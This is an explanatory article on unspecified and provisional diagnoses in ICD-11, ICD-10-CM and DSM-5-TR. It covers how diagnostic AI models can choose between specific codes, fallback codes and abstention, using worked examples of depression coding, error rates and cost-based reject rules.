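# Abstention and unspecified diagnoses in clinical AI

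## What an unspecified diagnosis is and why a model might give one

An unspecified diagnosis names a family of conditions but leaves the type or severity open because the information needed to determine it is missing. Doctors have long made such diagnoses, and the classifications that hospitals use for records, statistics and billing include codes for them. A diagnostic AI model often receives enough information to suspect a condition but too little to name it exactly. It can then guess a specific diagnosis (one at the finest level the classification offers), give a fallback answer (any permitted answer that commits to less), ask for the missing detail, or abstain by giving no diagnosis.

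A hypothetical patient reports three weeks of low mood and poor sleep. The record contains nothing about severity, manic symptoms (spells of abnormally high mood and energy) or earlier episodes of depression. Some systems must answer such a case with exactly one disease. In *ROUNDS* (2026), a study of how language models revise a diagnosis as evidence arrives, one prompt required the last line to be "FINAL DIAGNOSIS:" followed by a single disease name. Another prompt also accepted "ABSTAIN" when the information did not narrow the case to one confident answer.

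Suppose the single answer has to be a code from ICD-11, the current edition of the International Classification of Diseases, published by the World Health Organization (WHO). A likely choice is 6A70.1, "single episode depressive disorder, moderate, without psychotic symptoms", but very little of that is in the record. *Development and innovation in the ICD-11 chapter* explains that a depressive episode requires five of ten possible symptoms, including depressed mood or loss of pleasure. The patient has low mood and one other symptom, so the model has to supply three more. *6A70.5 Single episode depressive disorder, unspecified severity*, a page from the code-lookup service Find-A-Code, also requires low mood or lost interest during most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks, with some difficulty at work, at home or in social life. The patient's three weeks is long enough, but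 the model has to guess the rest. According to *Single episode depressive disorder*, an entry in CISMeF, a French catalogue of health terms, the patient must also never have had a manic, hypomanic (mildly manic) or mixed episode, because any of these would point to bipolar disorder. The model would also be adding the details "single", "moderate" and "without psychotic symptoms". Some of these guesses may be good, but a clinician who later reads 6A70.1 in the chart cannot tell which parts came from the patient and which from the model.

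### The tree of codes

ICD-11 arranges its codes as a tree, from chapter to block to category to finer codes. The 6 in 6A70.1 marks the chapter on mental disorders. Within that chapter, Find-A-Code's *Depressive disorders* lists a block that branches into single episode (6A70), recurrent (6A71), dysthymic (6A72, a long-lasting low mood) and mixed depressive and anxiety disorder (6A73). The codes under 6A70 distinguish mild, moderate and severe episodes, the last two with or without psychotic symptoms (Find-A-Code, *6A70 Single episode depressive disorder*).

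A fallback answer stops at a higher branch of the classification. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* reserves the final letter Z for "unspecified" codes, used when the source documents lack the detail, and Y for "other specified" codes, used when the detail is known but the classification has no specific code for it. WHO includes both because a statistical classification must have a place for every case. The table shows how much each answer would add to the example record.

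| Answer | What the model must assume |
|---|---|
| 6A70.1, single episode, moderate, without psychotic symptoms | Three more symptoms, impaired functioning, no earlier depression, no manic history, moderate severity, no psychosis |
| 6A70.5, single episode, unspecified severity | Three more symptoms, impaired functioning, no earlier depression, no manic history |
| 6A7Z, depressive disorders, unspecified | A depressive disorder of some type, impaired functioning, no manic history |
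| Symptom code for low mood or poor sleep | Nothing |

A broader diagnosis is always at least as likely to be correct as any specific diagnosis it includes, since everyone with a moderate single depressive episode, for example, also has a depressive disorder. Suppose a model gives a probability of 20% to a mild single episode, 25% to a moderate one, 10% to a severe one and 15% to recurrent depression. The probability of "depressive disorder" is then 70%, although no specific diagnosis has more than 25%.

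Human experts also agree more often on broader diagnoses. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026), two psychiatrists independently coded 1,048 case notes from a Romanian hospital. Where both found the information sufficient, they agreed on the full code in 79.9% of cases, on the category in 81.0% and on the broad group, such as all mood disorders, in 89.5%. The category leaves out the code's last digit, which for a depressive episode mostly records severity. When the psychiatrists agreed on the group but not the full code, they therefore differed mainly over which of several related disorders the patient had.

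Going up the tree is not always useful, though. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the US version of the older ICD-10, which has more than 70,000 codes, mentions sepsis 39 times across several chapters. One of those codes, A22.7, is for anthrax sepsis. If a model has high confidence in the sepsis but not in its cause, going up one branch from A22.7 would keep the anthrax and drop the sepsis.

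Official fallback codes can also contain guesses. WHO notes that before its Eighth Revision, the ICD treated an aortic aneurysm with no further description as a result of syphilis. More recently, according to the health insurer Humana, American coders recorded plain "depression" by default as F32.9, a code for major depressive disorder. AHA Coding Clinic's *Depression Not Otherwise Specified* (2021) then introduced F32.A, "Depression, unspecified", and noted that about 30% of patients report depressive symptoms to their primary care providers, while fewer than 10% of those patients have major depression. Even the new code involves a guess. AAPC's *ICD-10-CM Code for Depression, unspecified F32.A* shows that its category excludes bipolar disorder and recurrent depressive disorder, and the example record rules out neither.

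### Unknown severity, unknown type, unknown presence

The easiest case is one where only the severity is unknown. An interview might reveal three more symptoms and trouble at work, and find no earlier depression or manic episodes, without anyone asking how severe the depression is. Code 6A70.5 fits this situation exactly because it keeps everything the interview established and leaves only the severity open.

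If the interview establishes the symptoms, the trouble at work and the absence of mania, but doesn't cover earlier depression, the patient may have either a single episode or a recurrent disorder. 6A7Z covers both. If the interviewer had also skipped the question about mania, 6A7Z would be too specific, because CISMeF's *Depressive disorders* excludes anyone who has ever had a manic, mixed or hypomanic episode. The narrowest category that covers patients with and without such an episode is the whole group of mood disorders, F30–F39 in ICD-10.

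The patient as first described is in neither position. With two symptoms on record, it is unknown whether the patient has a disorder. The symptoms could be the start of a depressive episode, a reaction to some recent strain, or three bad weeks. An unspecified depressive code would be a mistake here because the code is a diagnosis of a depressive disorder. The mistake is tempting because "unspecified" sounds cautious. A model can instead record the complaint with a symptom code, ask about the other symptoms, or abstain.

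### Which systems face the choice

Chat-based diagnostic systems can ask the patient or clinician for missing information. Decision-support tools usually work from whatever is in the chart and make a suggestion that a clinician may reject. Automatic coding is a somewhat different task, since the system translates a clinician's note into codes and does not examine anyone. In one of Humana's examples, the note reads "Depression continue Duloxetine" (an antidepressant), and the correct code is F32.A, regardless of how severe the depression is. A coding system that is uncertain has to query the clinician who wrote the note.

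An image classifier cannot ask for more information, so it can only answer or abstain. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Uncertainty-Aware and Abstention-Enabled Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2026) describes a system that reads brain scans slice by slice. When its uncertainty passes a set threshold, it abstains and leaves the slice to an expert, mostly when the slice has low contrast or few diagnostic cues. Passing a case to a clinician in this way is called deferral. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) found in *Second opinion needed* that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no mechanism for abstaining. They argue that a model that can answer "I don't know" lets clinicians bring in further expertise or collect more data before settling on a diagnosis.

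### Counting the errors

The model misses a diagnosis (a false negative) if the example patient has a depressive disorder and the model does not name it, and it overdiagnoses (a false positive) if it names a depressive disorder the patient does not have. Calculating the rates of these errors requires a group of patients. In an invented example, 100 people arrive with low mood and poor sleep, 40 of them have a depressive disorder, and two models each either name the disorder or abstain.

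| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Names a depressive disorder | 80 | 30 |
| Correct | 36 | 24 |
| Overdiagnoses | 44 | 6 |
| Missed diagnoses | 4 | 16 |
| Sensitivity | 36/40 = 90% | 24/40 = 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 36/80 = 45% | 24/30 = 80% |
| Coverage | 80% | 30% |

Sensitivity is the share of conditions present that the model names: the chance that the example patient, if ill, gets the diagnosis. Positive predictive value is the share of the model's diagnoses that are correct, so it tells the patient how far to believe a diagnosis once the model has made it. Coverage is the share of cases in which the model gives a diagnosis instead of abstaining. (Statisticians also use "coverage" for how often a set of candidate answers contains the true one, and Kompa and colleagues use it that way.)

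Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the illness is among the patients. Suppose the cautious model still correctly diagnoses 60% of the ill and wrongly labels 10% of the well, but only 10 of the 100 people are ill, which is roughly the upper limit in AHA Coding Clinic's figure for primary care. The model now makes 6 correct diagnoses and 9 false ones, so its positive predictive value drops from 80% to 40%.

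All these measures compare the model's answer with what the patient has. Presacan and colleagues add two that compare it with what the record can support. Under-abstention means diagnosing a case that experts judge to have insufficient information, and over-abstention means abstaining on a case that they judge to have enough. A model that answers "depressive disorder" from a record of only low mood and poor sleep has under-abstained, even if the diagnosis turns out to be right and raises its sensitivity. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of depression, about 40 of them have it.

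### Two meanings of overdiagnosis

In research on screening, overdiagnosis instead means detecting a real abnormality that would never have harmed the person if left undiscovered, as *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* defines it. The test result is correct, but it still harms the patient through fear, stigma, trouble with insurance and treatment that cannot help. Thyroid cancer is a standard example. *Beyond Overdiagnosis* reports estimates that in regions with high medical resources, almost half of cases in men and more than 80% of cases in women may be overdiagnosed.

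Hofmann (2017), in *On the Social Construction of Overdiagnosis*, stresses that nobody can observe this sort of overdiagnosis in an individual patient, because a doctor cannot know how the condition would have developed untreated. Researchers have to estimate it by comparing large groups. Most AI studies instead use "overdiagnosis" to mean false positives, which are far easier to count if there is a trusted reference diagnosis. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025), for instance, uses the word for cases where models and mental health professionals diagnosed borderline personality disorder too often in people who had described their lives in writing. *Survey of public definitions of the term ‘overdiagnosis’ in the UK* notes that academics and clinicians use the word inconsistently, so a reader moving between the two literatures should check which meaning applies.

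Here overdiagnosis means a false positive, rather than the correct diagnosis of a harmless condition. A model that never made a false positive could still find a great many harmless conditions if someone used it to screen people without symptoms. Abstaining on uncertain cases does little to prevent this, since the model may be quite certain of these diagnoses, and correct.

### The central trade-off

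Going from the bold model to the cautious one removes 38 overdiagnoses and adds 12 missed diagnoses. With a fixed model and a fixed record, more caution usually means fewer unsupported diagnoses and more conditions left unnamed. Real models show the same trade-off. *MentalBench* (2026), a psychiatric test, found that models tended to give either too many diagnoses or too few, and Presacan and colleagues found that prompts permitting abstention reduced premature diagnoses but increased missed ones.

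Patients worry about missed diagnoses and are less aware of the harm an unnecessary diagnosis can do, according to *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*. The count of missed diagnoses doesn't show whether a model deferred its unanswered cases to a clinician or simply gave no answer. If the cautious model defers its 70 unanswered cases, a clinician may find most of the 16 ill patients among them the same day; otherwise, perhaps nobody will. But deferring every case would leave the clinician with the whole workload. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), a study of models that grade medical answers, describes the aim as deferring the likely errors while keeping useful coverage, which requires a model that can distinguish its weak answers from its strong ones.

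New information can make a diagnosis both more specific and more likely to be correct. For the example patient, the answers to a few questions about other symptoms, daily functioning, earlier depression and past mania might justify a specific diagnosis or show that there is no disorder.

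## Choosing the answers the model may give

Often nobody can supply the missing facts in time, so the model has to pick from the answers its builder has permitted. The eight answers below run roughly from most to least committed.

| Answer | What it claims | When it is right | How a model can misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific code | The condition, its type and its severity | The record supports every part | Filling gaps with the commonest type or severity |
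| Family, severity unspecified | The condition is present | The record establishes the condition but not how bad it is | Hiding doubt about whether the patient is ill at all |
| Other specified | A condition with known details that has no code of its own or falls short of full criteria | The details are on record | Treating it as a drawer for unclear cases |
| Provisional diagnosis | A named condition, expected but unconfirmed | Somebody is about to get the missing facts | Leaving it in place when nobody does |
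| Ranked list of candidates | The true condition is probably among those named | A clinician will read it, and one more question or test can separate the candidates | Listing so many that one has to be right |
| Symptom code | The complaint or finding itself | Nobody has established a diagnosis yet | Retreating to it when the record supports a diagnosis |
| No disorder | The patient has none of the conditions the system covers | Somebody has looked for them and found none | Reading silence in the record as a negative finding |
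| Abstention | Nothing about the patient | No other answer has enough support | Avoiding hard cases that the record does settle |

"No disorder" rules out every condition the system covers, although it is low in the table because it names none. If it is wrong, the patient's condition has been missed and nobody is likely to look for it again. "Mild" also looks more cautious than it is. A model unsure whether a patient is depressed may choose a mild episode as a compromise, but a mild episode still has to meet the criteria for a depressive episode.

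### What American coders may record

American hospitals and clinics record diagnoses in ICD-10-CM, the US version of ICD-10. Federal law requires them to follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), written by two government bodies, CMS (the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services) and NCHS (the National Center for Health Statistics). The current edition covers October 2026 to September 2027.

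These rules define "other" and "unspecified" codes as WHO does. Some categories have no "unspecified" code, and their "other specified" code may stand for both, so the code alone doesn't show whether the coder knew something unusual or nothing further.

CMS and NCHS describe unspecified and symptom codes as acceptable and sometimes necessary. Coders should code each visit "to the level of certainty known for that encounter". If a doctor has established pneumonia but not which type, the unspecified pneumonia code is accurate. If there is no definite diagnosis by the end of the visit, the coder reports the symptoms. It is inappropriate to choose a specific code that the record does not support or to run medically unnecessary tests to reach one, though payment rules can push clinicians towards both.

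A model also needs to read the whole file before choosing an unspecified code. Humana's *Major depression/Major depressive disorder*, a coding guide for doctors' offices, has an example in which the final assessment gives only "recurrent major depression", but the history earlier in the same note describes it as moderate. The correct code is F33.1, for recurrent, moderate major depression. A model that read only the assessment would report the severity as missing. Even when the record doesn't show, for example, which side of the body a condition affects, CMS and NCHS want coders to use "unspecified side" only rarely, when nobody can clarify it.

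All of this concerns coding. Coders rely on the diagnosis stated by the provider (the practitioner legally accountable for it) and do not check it against clinical criteria, but a diagnostic model has to. In another of Humana's examples, the past history lists bipolar depression, and the assessment reads "moderate episode of recurrent major depressive disorder". Humana assigns F33.1 because bipolar depression appears in the note only as history. That may be right for coding, but a diagnostic model that gave the same answer would have overlooked a history that, if true, rules out recurrent depression.

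A model that writes ICD-10-CM codes also cannot answer with a bare category such as "F32", because only complete codes are valid for reporting. To indicate the category without a more specific diagnosis, it has to use an unspecified code within that category. Whether that code means only that the diagnosis falls within the category depends on the category, as the depression codes below show.

### "Probable" in the clinic and in the hospital

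Suppose the example patient has now had a longer interview, and the clinician, working with the model, writes "probable major depression".

If this was an office visit, the coder cannot code major depression. The outpatient rule forbids coding any diagnosis that the clinician has qualified as "probable", "suspected", a "working diagnosis" or a similar term. The coder instead codes what is certain, which here is low mood and poor sleep.

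If the patient was in a psychiatric hospital and the discharge diagnosis has the same wording, the coder must treat the condition as if it were established and use F32.9, major depressive disorder, single episode, unspecified. CMS and NCHS explain that the tests, observation and first treatment for a suspected condition are much like those for a confirmed one. The rule makes some sense if the code is meant to describe what the hospital did, but it makes the code a poor guide to what the patient has.

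If a calibrated model gives each of 100 such patients a 70% chance of major depression, about 70 of them have it. The hospital's coded data would show 100 cases, about 30 of them overdiagnoses, while the clinic's would show none and omit about 70 real cases. Anyone who later trains or tests a model on these codes will have one of these errors in their data, depending on where the records came from. One exception is HIV, which coders may record only when it is confirmed, even for hospital inpatients, although the clinician's statement counts as confirmation.

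Other hedging words have their own coding rules. A "borderline" diagnosis at discharge counts as confirmed, whatever the setting, unless the classification has a separate entry for it, as it does for borderline diabetes. When a hospital clinician documents two contrasting diagnoses as "either/or", coders record both as if confirmed. A discharge summary that reads "either major depression or adjustment disorder" (a reaction to a stressful event) can therefore put both conditions in the patient's file, since AAPC's *ICD-10-CM Code for Depressive episode F32* shows that the classification allows the two codes together. A ranked list is useful to a clinician who is still deciding, but for this reason it should not go automatically into the discharge diagnosis. A builder should also fix the model's expressions of doubt in advance, because changing "probable" to "borderline" can change the code.

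### The same labels in DSM-5-TR and ICD-11

DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, uses the same labels with a different meaning. Both "other specified" and "unspecified" are for patients whose symptoms cause significant distress or impairment but don't meet the full criteria for any specific disorder. According to *Use of the Manual* (2022), from the Desk Reference to the Diagnostic Criteria From DSM-5-TR, clinicians use "other specified" when they state why the criteria aren't met and "unspecified" when they don't. For example, a clinician whose patient has persistent hallucinations and no other psychotic symptom can record either an other specified psychotic disorder "with persistent auditory hallucinations" or simply an unspecified one.

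In ICD-10-CM, "unspecified" means that the record lacks the detail, whereas in DSM-5-TR the clinician may know the detail and have chosen not to record it. DSM-5-TR also permits an unspecified diagnosis as a placeholder when a full assessment is impossible, as in an emergency department. This comes close to allowing the diagnosis for a patient who may have no disorder. But the diagnosis still requires distress or impairment, and the example patient, who has two symptoms and nothing on record about daily life, does not meet that requirement.

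ICD-11 keeps the meanings closer to those in ICD-10-CM but has a separate code for missing severity. The table gives the nearest equivalents.

| What somebody has established | ICD-10-CM | ICD-11 | DSM-5-TR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single depressive episode, severity unknown | F32.9 | 6A70.5 | Major depressive disorder, single episode, unspecified |
| A depressive disorder, type unknown | F32.A, although its category excludes recurrent depression | 6A7Z | Unspecified depressive disorder |
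| A depressive disorder with known details that fits no specific entry | F32.89 | 6A7Y | Other specified depressive disorder, with the reason |

*Clinically Important changes to criteria sets in DSM-5-TR* explains that depressive symptoms that develop in response to a stressor, but fall short of a specific depressive disorder, are diagnosed as adjustment disorder rather than as other specified or unspecified depressive disorder. A model therefore needs information about recent events before it uses either category. The other specified category can also cover a full major depressive episode in someone who already has a psychotic disorder such as schizophrenia, so it doesn't always mean a milder illness.

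DSM-5-TR added "unspecified mood disorder" for patients whose symptoms could belong to either depression or bipolar disorder, and a NetCE training course lists it among the new entries. It is the sensible diagnosis when nobody has asked the patient about mania.

The third DSM-5-TR device is the modifier "provisional", which the clinician writes after the name of a disorder when there is not enough information now but a strong presumption that there will be. The manual's example is a patient who seems to have major depression but cannot give an adequate history, when the clinician expects to interview a relative or obtain old records. Once these confirm that the patient meets the criteria, the clinician removes the modifier. Clinicians also use "provisional" when the diagnosis depends on how long the symptoms last. Schizophreniform disorder lasts at least one month and less than six, so the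 diagnosis is provisional while the symptoms continue, and it changes to schizophrenia if they are still present after six months.

Low confidence alone does not justify a provisional diagnosis. A model that gives one should also name the fact still needed and the person who will get it. The word "provisional" is part of the written diagnosis but not of the code, so software that stores only the code will turn a provisional diagnosis into a plain one. "Provisional" is not on CMS and NCHS's list of uncertain terms, but the list extends to similar terms, so coders would presumably treat it like "probable".

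### F32.9 and F32.A

The American codes for a single depressive episode show how much an "unspecified" code can still claim. The titles are those that CMS publishes.

| Code | Title | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| F32.0 | Major depressive disorder, single episode, mild | Major depression, and mild |
| F32.1 | Major depressive disorder, single episode, moderate | Major depression, and moderate |
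| F32.2 | Major depressive disorder, single episode, severe without psychotic features | Major depression, severe, and no psychosis |
| F32.9 | Major depressive disorder, single episode, unspecified | Major depression |
| F32.A | Depression, unspecified | Some form of depression, major or not |

The diagnosis codes F32.9 and F32.A both end in "unspecified", but in F32.9 the word covers only the details of a major depression that somebody has diagnosed. AutoICD API's *Major depressive disorder, single episode, unspecified*, a page from a code-lookup service, gives the alternative term "Major depression NOS" (not otherwise specified). The service's page for F32.A, *Depression, unspecified*, gives "Depression NOS" and "Depressive disorder NOS". SMFM's *New/Updated ICD-10-CM Diagnosis Codes for 2022*, from a society of specialists in high-risk pregnancy, says that F32.A is for occasions when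 the provider does not know the nature of the patient's depression.

A model that chooses between these codes is making a clinical decision. According to AHA Coding Clinic's figure for primary care, a model that gave F32.9 to 100 patients with depressive symptoms would wrongly diagnose major depression in more than 90 of them. Giving them F32.A would avoid that error but would still be wrong for every patient whose symptoms do not amount to a depressive disorder, and the figure doesn't show how many such patients there are.

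The code depends on whether somebody has established major depression and, if so, whether its severity is on record. Major depression with a recorded severity is coded F32.0, F32.1 or F32.2 (or F32.3, if a severe episode has psychotic features). If the severity isn't recorded, the code is F32.9. A clinician's diagnosis of plain "depression" is coded F32.A, and a coding model must keep that code even if the note suggests major depression. AHA Coding Clinic describes such a case: a 25-year-old who feels lonely and sad and has lost interest in hobbies, and whose doctor diagnosed "depression". If the note contains no diagnosis at all, only the symptoms can be coded.

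Records from before October 2021 need care as training data, because F32.9, a code for major depression, was then the default for plain depression. According to Humana, that default "statistically inflated the incidence of major depressive disorder". A model trained on those records will learn to associate vague notes with that code.

Such defaults also differ between countries. WA Health (2013), the health department of Western Australia, told coders to record "major depressive episode" without a stated severity as F32.2, severe without psychotic symptoms. An earlier decision, from 2010, had assigned the same words to F32.9. The new decision followed a change in the index of Australia's edition of ICD-10, which now directed coders from "major" to "severe", and did not mean that patients were more severely ill. A builder who moves a model from one country to another has to check these defaults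 against the local edition, since the same code may be used under different rules.

### Faults in the list of answers

The most common shortcut is to add a single "unspecified" option to a list of specific diagnoses. For depression, that option could mean that the severity is unknown, that the type is unknown, or that it is unclear whether the patient has depression at all. The first calls for a few questions about severity, the second for a history of earlier episodes and mania, and the third for a full assessment. A clinician cannot tell from the label which of these the patient needs.

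Hospital coding already distinguishes two kinds of unknown answer. American hospitals report whether each diagnosed condition was present when the patient was admitted. Besides yes and no, CMS and NCHS provide U for cases where the documentation is insufficient and W for cases where the clinician has said that the answer cannot be determined. Coders should ask the clinician before they use U. A diagnostic model can likewise distinguish a fact that somebody could still supply from one that nobody can.

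If the list of answers leaves out "no disorder", a model that assesses a well person must either diagnose a disorder that isn't there or abstain, and its abstentions become hard to interpret. In the invented example of 100 patients, the cautious model abstained on 70, of whom 54 had no depressive disorder. A reader couldn't tell in how many of those 54 cases the model had found good evidence of health and in how many it had too little information. The list could borrow a "no disorder" option from either classification. NetCE lists "no diagnosis or condition" among the new DSM-5-TR entries, and ICD-10-CM has codes for general examinations without abnormal findings. The wording of an abstention option also affects how often models choose it.

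The words "unspecified" and "other" also cause trouble when software searches for a code by its title. Hanswadkar, Kanchi and colleagues (2025), in *Searching Clinical Data Using Generative AI*, built a search tool at the company Tursio that turns a request such as "show sepsis patients" into the matching ICD-10 codes. The tool's basic version counts the words a request shares with each code's description, and tries looser kinds of similarity only if there are no exact matches. It was 97% accurate for top-level codes and 57% accurate one level down, partly because parent and child codes often use different words. The researchers report that vague terms such as "unspecified" and "other" were a bigger problem, because they occur at every level and lead the search into unrelated branches. Giving those words less weight helped only moderately.

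The depression codes suggest why. Suppose a model writes "depressive disorder, unspecified" and a search of this kind looks for the code. The correct code is F32.A, but its title, "Depression, unspecified", shares only one word with the model's phrase, the same number as "Low back pain, unspecified". "Bipolar disorder, unspecified" shares two. F32.9, "Major depressive disorder, single episode, unspecified", shares three, so the search returns major depression. Ignoring the word "unspecified" doesn't change the result, because F32.9 still shares two words and F32.A then shares none.

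Hanswadkar and colleagues got better results by changing the tree. They moved codes up a level when their descriptions shared no words with the parent's, which raised accuracy from 57% to 74%. But flattening three levels lowered accuracy at the top from 97% to about 85%. For a diagnostic model with a short list of permitted answers, it is simpler to skip the search and use a fixed table that links each answer to its code.

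### A sample output format

Separate fields for the condition, its severity and the model's uncertainty remove most of these faults, because the model no longer has to combine all three in a single label. The format below shows the example patient twice, first as originally described and then after an interview that established a single depressive episode but did not cover severity.

| Field | Permitted values | Two symptoms on record | Episode established |
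|---|---|---|---|
| Answer type | One of the eight answers | Symptom code | Family, severity unspecified |
| Family | A category, or "not established" | Not established | Single episode depressive disorder |
| Severity | Mild, moderate, severe, unknown, does not apply | Does not apply | Unknown |
| Certainty | Established, suspected, undetermined, ruled out | Undetermined | Established |
| Reason for any gap | Absent from the record, or nobody can tell | Absent from the record | Absent from the record |
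| Missing facts | A list | Other symptoms, daily functioning, past mania, earlier depression, recent stressors | How severe the symptoms are |
| Evidence | Passages from the record | Three weeks of low mood and poor sleep | The interview answers that meet the criteria |
| Code and title | From the fixed table | Codes for low mood and poor sleep | 6A70.5 in ICD-11, F32.9 in ICD-10-CM |

Certainty and severity need separate fields because they vary independently. A patient can have a suspected severe episode or an established mild one. Separate fields should also make the model less likely to answer "mild" just because the diagnosis is uncertain. A suspected diagnosis can also include a probability, if the builder has checked that the model's probabilities are calibrated.

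The last field holds both the code and its title so that a clinician can notice a mismatch. If a builder lets the model write the code itself, asking for both may improve the answer. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on outpatient notes with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 32.7 for the code alone, 40.6 for the code followed by its description, and 30.4 for the description followed by the code. The order therefore seems to matter, though newer models may behave differently.

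Yuan and colleagues also had a model compare each proposed code with its neighbours in the classification before choosing one. Many of the errors they found were confusions between closely related codes, such as hypertensive heart disease with heart failure instead of without it. F32.9 and F32.A are neighbours of this kind, and checking both titles again is an easy precaution.

Ordinary software can then check the fields against each other before anybody sees the answer. It should reject any answer that gives a severity without an established or suspected family, a provisional diagnosis with no missing facts listed, or "no disorder" while the main symptoms are still listed as missing.

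## Setting the point at which the model falls back

Once a builder has chosen the permitted answers, the model needs a rule for picking one. The standard approach is to assign a penalty to each kind of mistake and pick the answer with the lowest expected penalty, which is the average penalty the model would incur by giving that answer to many patients with the same probabilities.

### Chow's rule

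The simplest rule of this kind is for a model that can only answer or abstain. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, a paper on the theory of abstention, credits it to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and c for abstaining. If the most likely diagnosis has probability p, the expected penalty for giving it is 1 − p, the chance that it is wrong. The model should therefore abstain when 1 − p is greater than c, which means when p is below 1 − c.

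*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with c = 0.2, which makes five abstentions as bad as one error. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the model should then name the illness if its probability is above 80%, rule it out if below 20%, and otherwise abstain. The probabilities needn't be exact, since the model gives the same answer at 88% as at 96%, but they must fall on the right side of each cut-off.

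The penalty for abstaining can also differ from case to case, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows. It is small if a psychiatrist can see the patient within the hour and much larger if the next appointment is in three months. If it is as large as the penalty for an error, the cut-off falls to zero and the model should always guess. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule creates this incentive whenever it scores mistakes and abstentions the same.

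Developers do not always base the threshold on how bad each outcome would be. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a system that asks about symptoms until the probability of one diagnosis passes 95%, no remaining question would be informative, or it has asked five questions. Chow's rule would give the 95% threshold if asking one more question were certain to settle the diagnosis and were a twentieth as bad as a wrong diagnosis.

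*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026) describes a model that withheld its answer if its confidence was below 60% or its probabilities were too evenly spread. Alshamlan chose both limits by trial. On 1,000 test images the model withheld 18 answers, 12 of them wrong, and the error rate fell from 3.40% for all images to 2.24% for those it answered. Withholding 18 answers to avoid 12 errors is worthwhile if an abstention is less than two-thirds as harmful as an error. Other limits might have done better, but Alshamlan could not check because the study had not kept the probabilities for each image.

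### Choosing a level of the tree

Chow's rule treats all wrong answers alike, although calling a severe depressive episode moderate is usually a smaller mistake than diagnosing depression in someone who doesn't have it. The rule also doesn't include unspecified codes as an option. The invented penalties below are for a model that can diagnose a depressive episode and state its severity, diagnose one without stating severity, or abstain.

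| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| Right family, right severity | 0 |
| Right family, severity unspecified | 0.2 |
| Abstention | 0.35 |
| Right family, wrong severity | 0.5 |
| Wrong family, including a patient with no disorder | 1 |

Suppose that after an interview the example patient has an 85% chance of a depressive episode. If it is one, there is a 45% chance that it is moderate, the likeliest severity. The expected costs are:

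- Moderate episode: 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.384
- Episode of unspecified severity: 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32
- Abstention: 0.35

The unspecified code is the cheapest, though not by much. Other probabilities lead to other answers.

| Chance of a depressive episode | Chance that it is moderate | Specific code | Unspecified code | Abstention | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 45% | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.350 | Unspecified |
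| 85% | 90% | 0.193 | 0.320 | 0.350 | Specific |
| 75% | 45% | 0.456 | 0.400 | 0.350 | Abstention |

Two cut-offs follow from these penalties. The specific and unspecified codes carry the same risk of naming the wrong family, so the choice between them depends only on the severity. If q is the probability that the episode is moderate, coding it as moderate has an expected penalty of 0.5 × (1 − q), and leaving the severity unspecified has a penalty of 0.2. Coding it as moderate therefore has the lower expected penalty when q is above 60%.

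If p is the chance of a depressive episode, the unspecified code has an expected penalty of (1 − p) + 0.2p, which is less than the 0.35 for abstaining when p is above 0.65/0.8, or about 81%. That cut-off applies only when the severity is uncertain. If q is 90%, the specific code beats abstention whenever p is above about 68%, because a correct answer is then worth more. A model that abstained whenever p was below 81%, before looking at severity, would abstain too often, so comparing the expected penalties of all three options is safer.

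The penalty of 0.2 for lost detail matters a lot. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), a study of rare diseases, counted a prediction as correct if it named the category directly above the true disease. Such a score has no penalty for lost detail, so a model tuned to it gains nothing by naming the severity unless it is certain. How much lost detail matters also depends on what happens after the answer. In *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, a system for blood cancers assigns a generic class when the diagnosis is pending or ambiguous. It then usually searches past cases from all disease groups, so a vague answer can still lead to useful evidence.

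### Origins in image recognition

The idea of falling back to a broader category in a tree of labels comes from work on photographs. In *Hedging Your Bets*, Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012) built classifiers that could label a picture "kangaroo", "mammal" or "animal", depending on their confidence. An answer was correct if it was the true label or any category above it. A model could then get everything right by calling every object an "entity", the root of the tree, so the researchers also rewarded each correct answer for the information it gave. They measured information in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. The classifier had to maximize this reward while keeping its accuracy above a chosen level.

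The model picks the answer with the highest (r + λ) × p, where r is the reward, p is the probability and λ is the same for every image. A higher λ favors being right over being specific, and the researchers' algorithm searches for the λ that meets the accuracy target. In a tree of 64 diagnoses, four of them severities of a depressive episode, the specific code would be worth 6 bits, the unspecified code 4 and abstention 0. For the patient with probabilities of 85% and 45%, these answers score 4.6, 8.5 and 6 when λ is 6, so the model gives the unspecified code. When λ is 30, they score 13.8, 28.9 and 30, so it abstains.

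On a set of 1,000 kinds of object, an ordinary classifier that always gave an exact label was right 41.5% of the time. With a target of 90% accuracy, Deng and colleagues' classifier gave an exact label for 28% of images, a broader category for 55% and the root category, which amounts to abstaining, for 17%. Bits of information are a poor measure of a diagnosis's value in medicine. If WHO split depressive episodes into twice as many codes, the rewards would change even if treatment stayed the same. The method accepts other rewards, and a diagnostic system should use rewards based on clinical usefulness.

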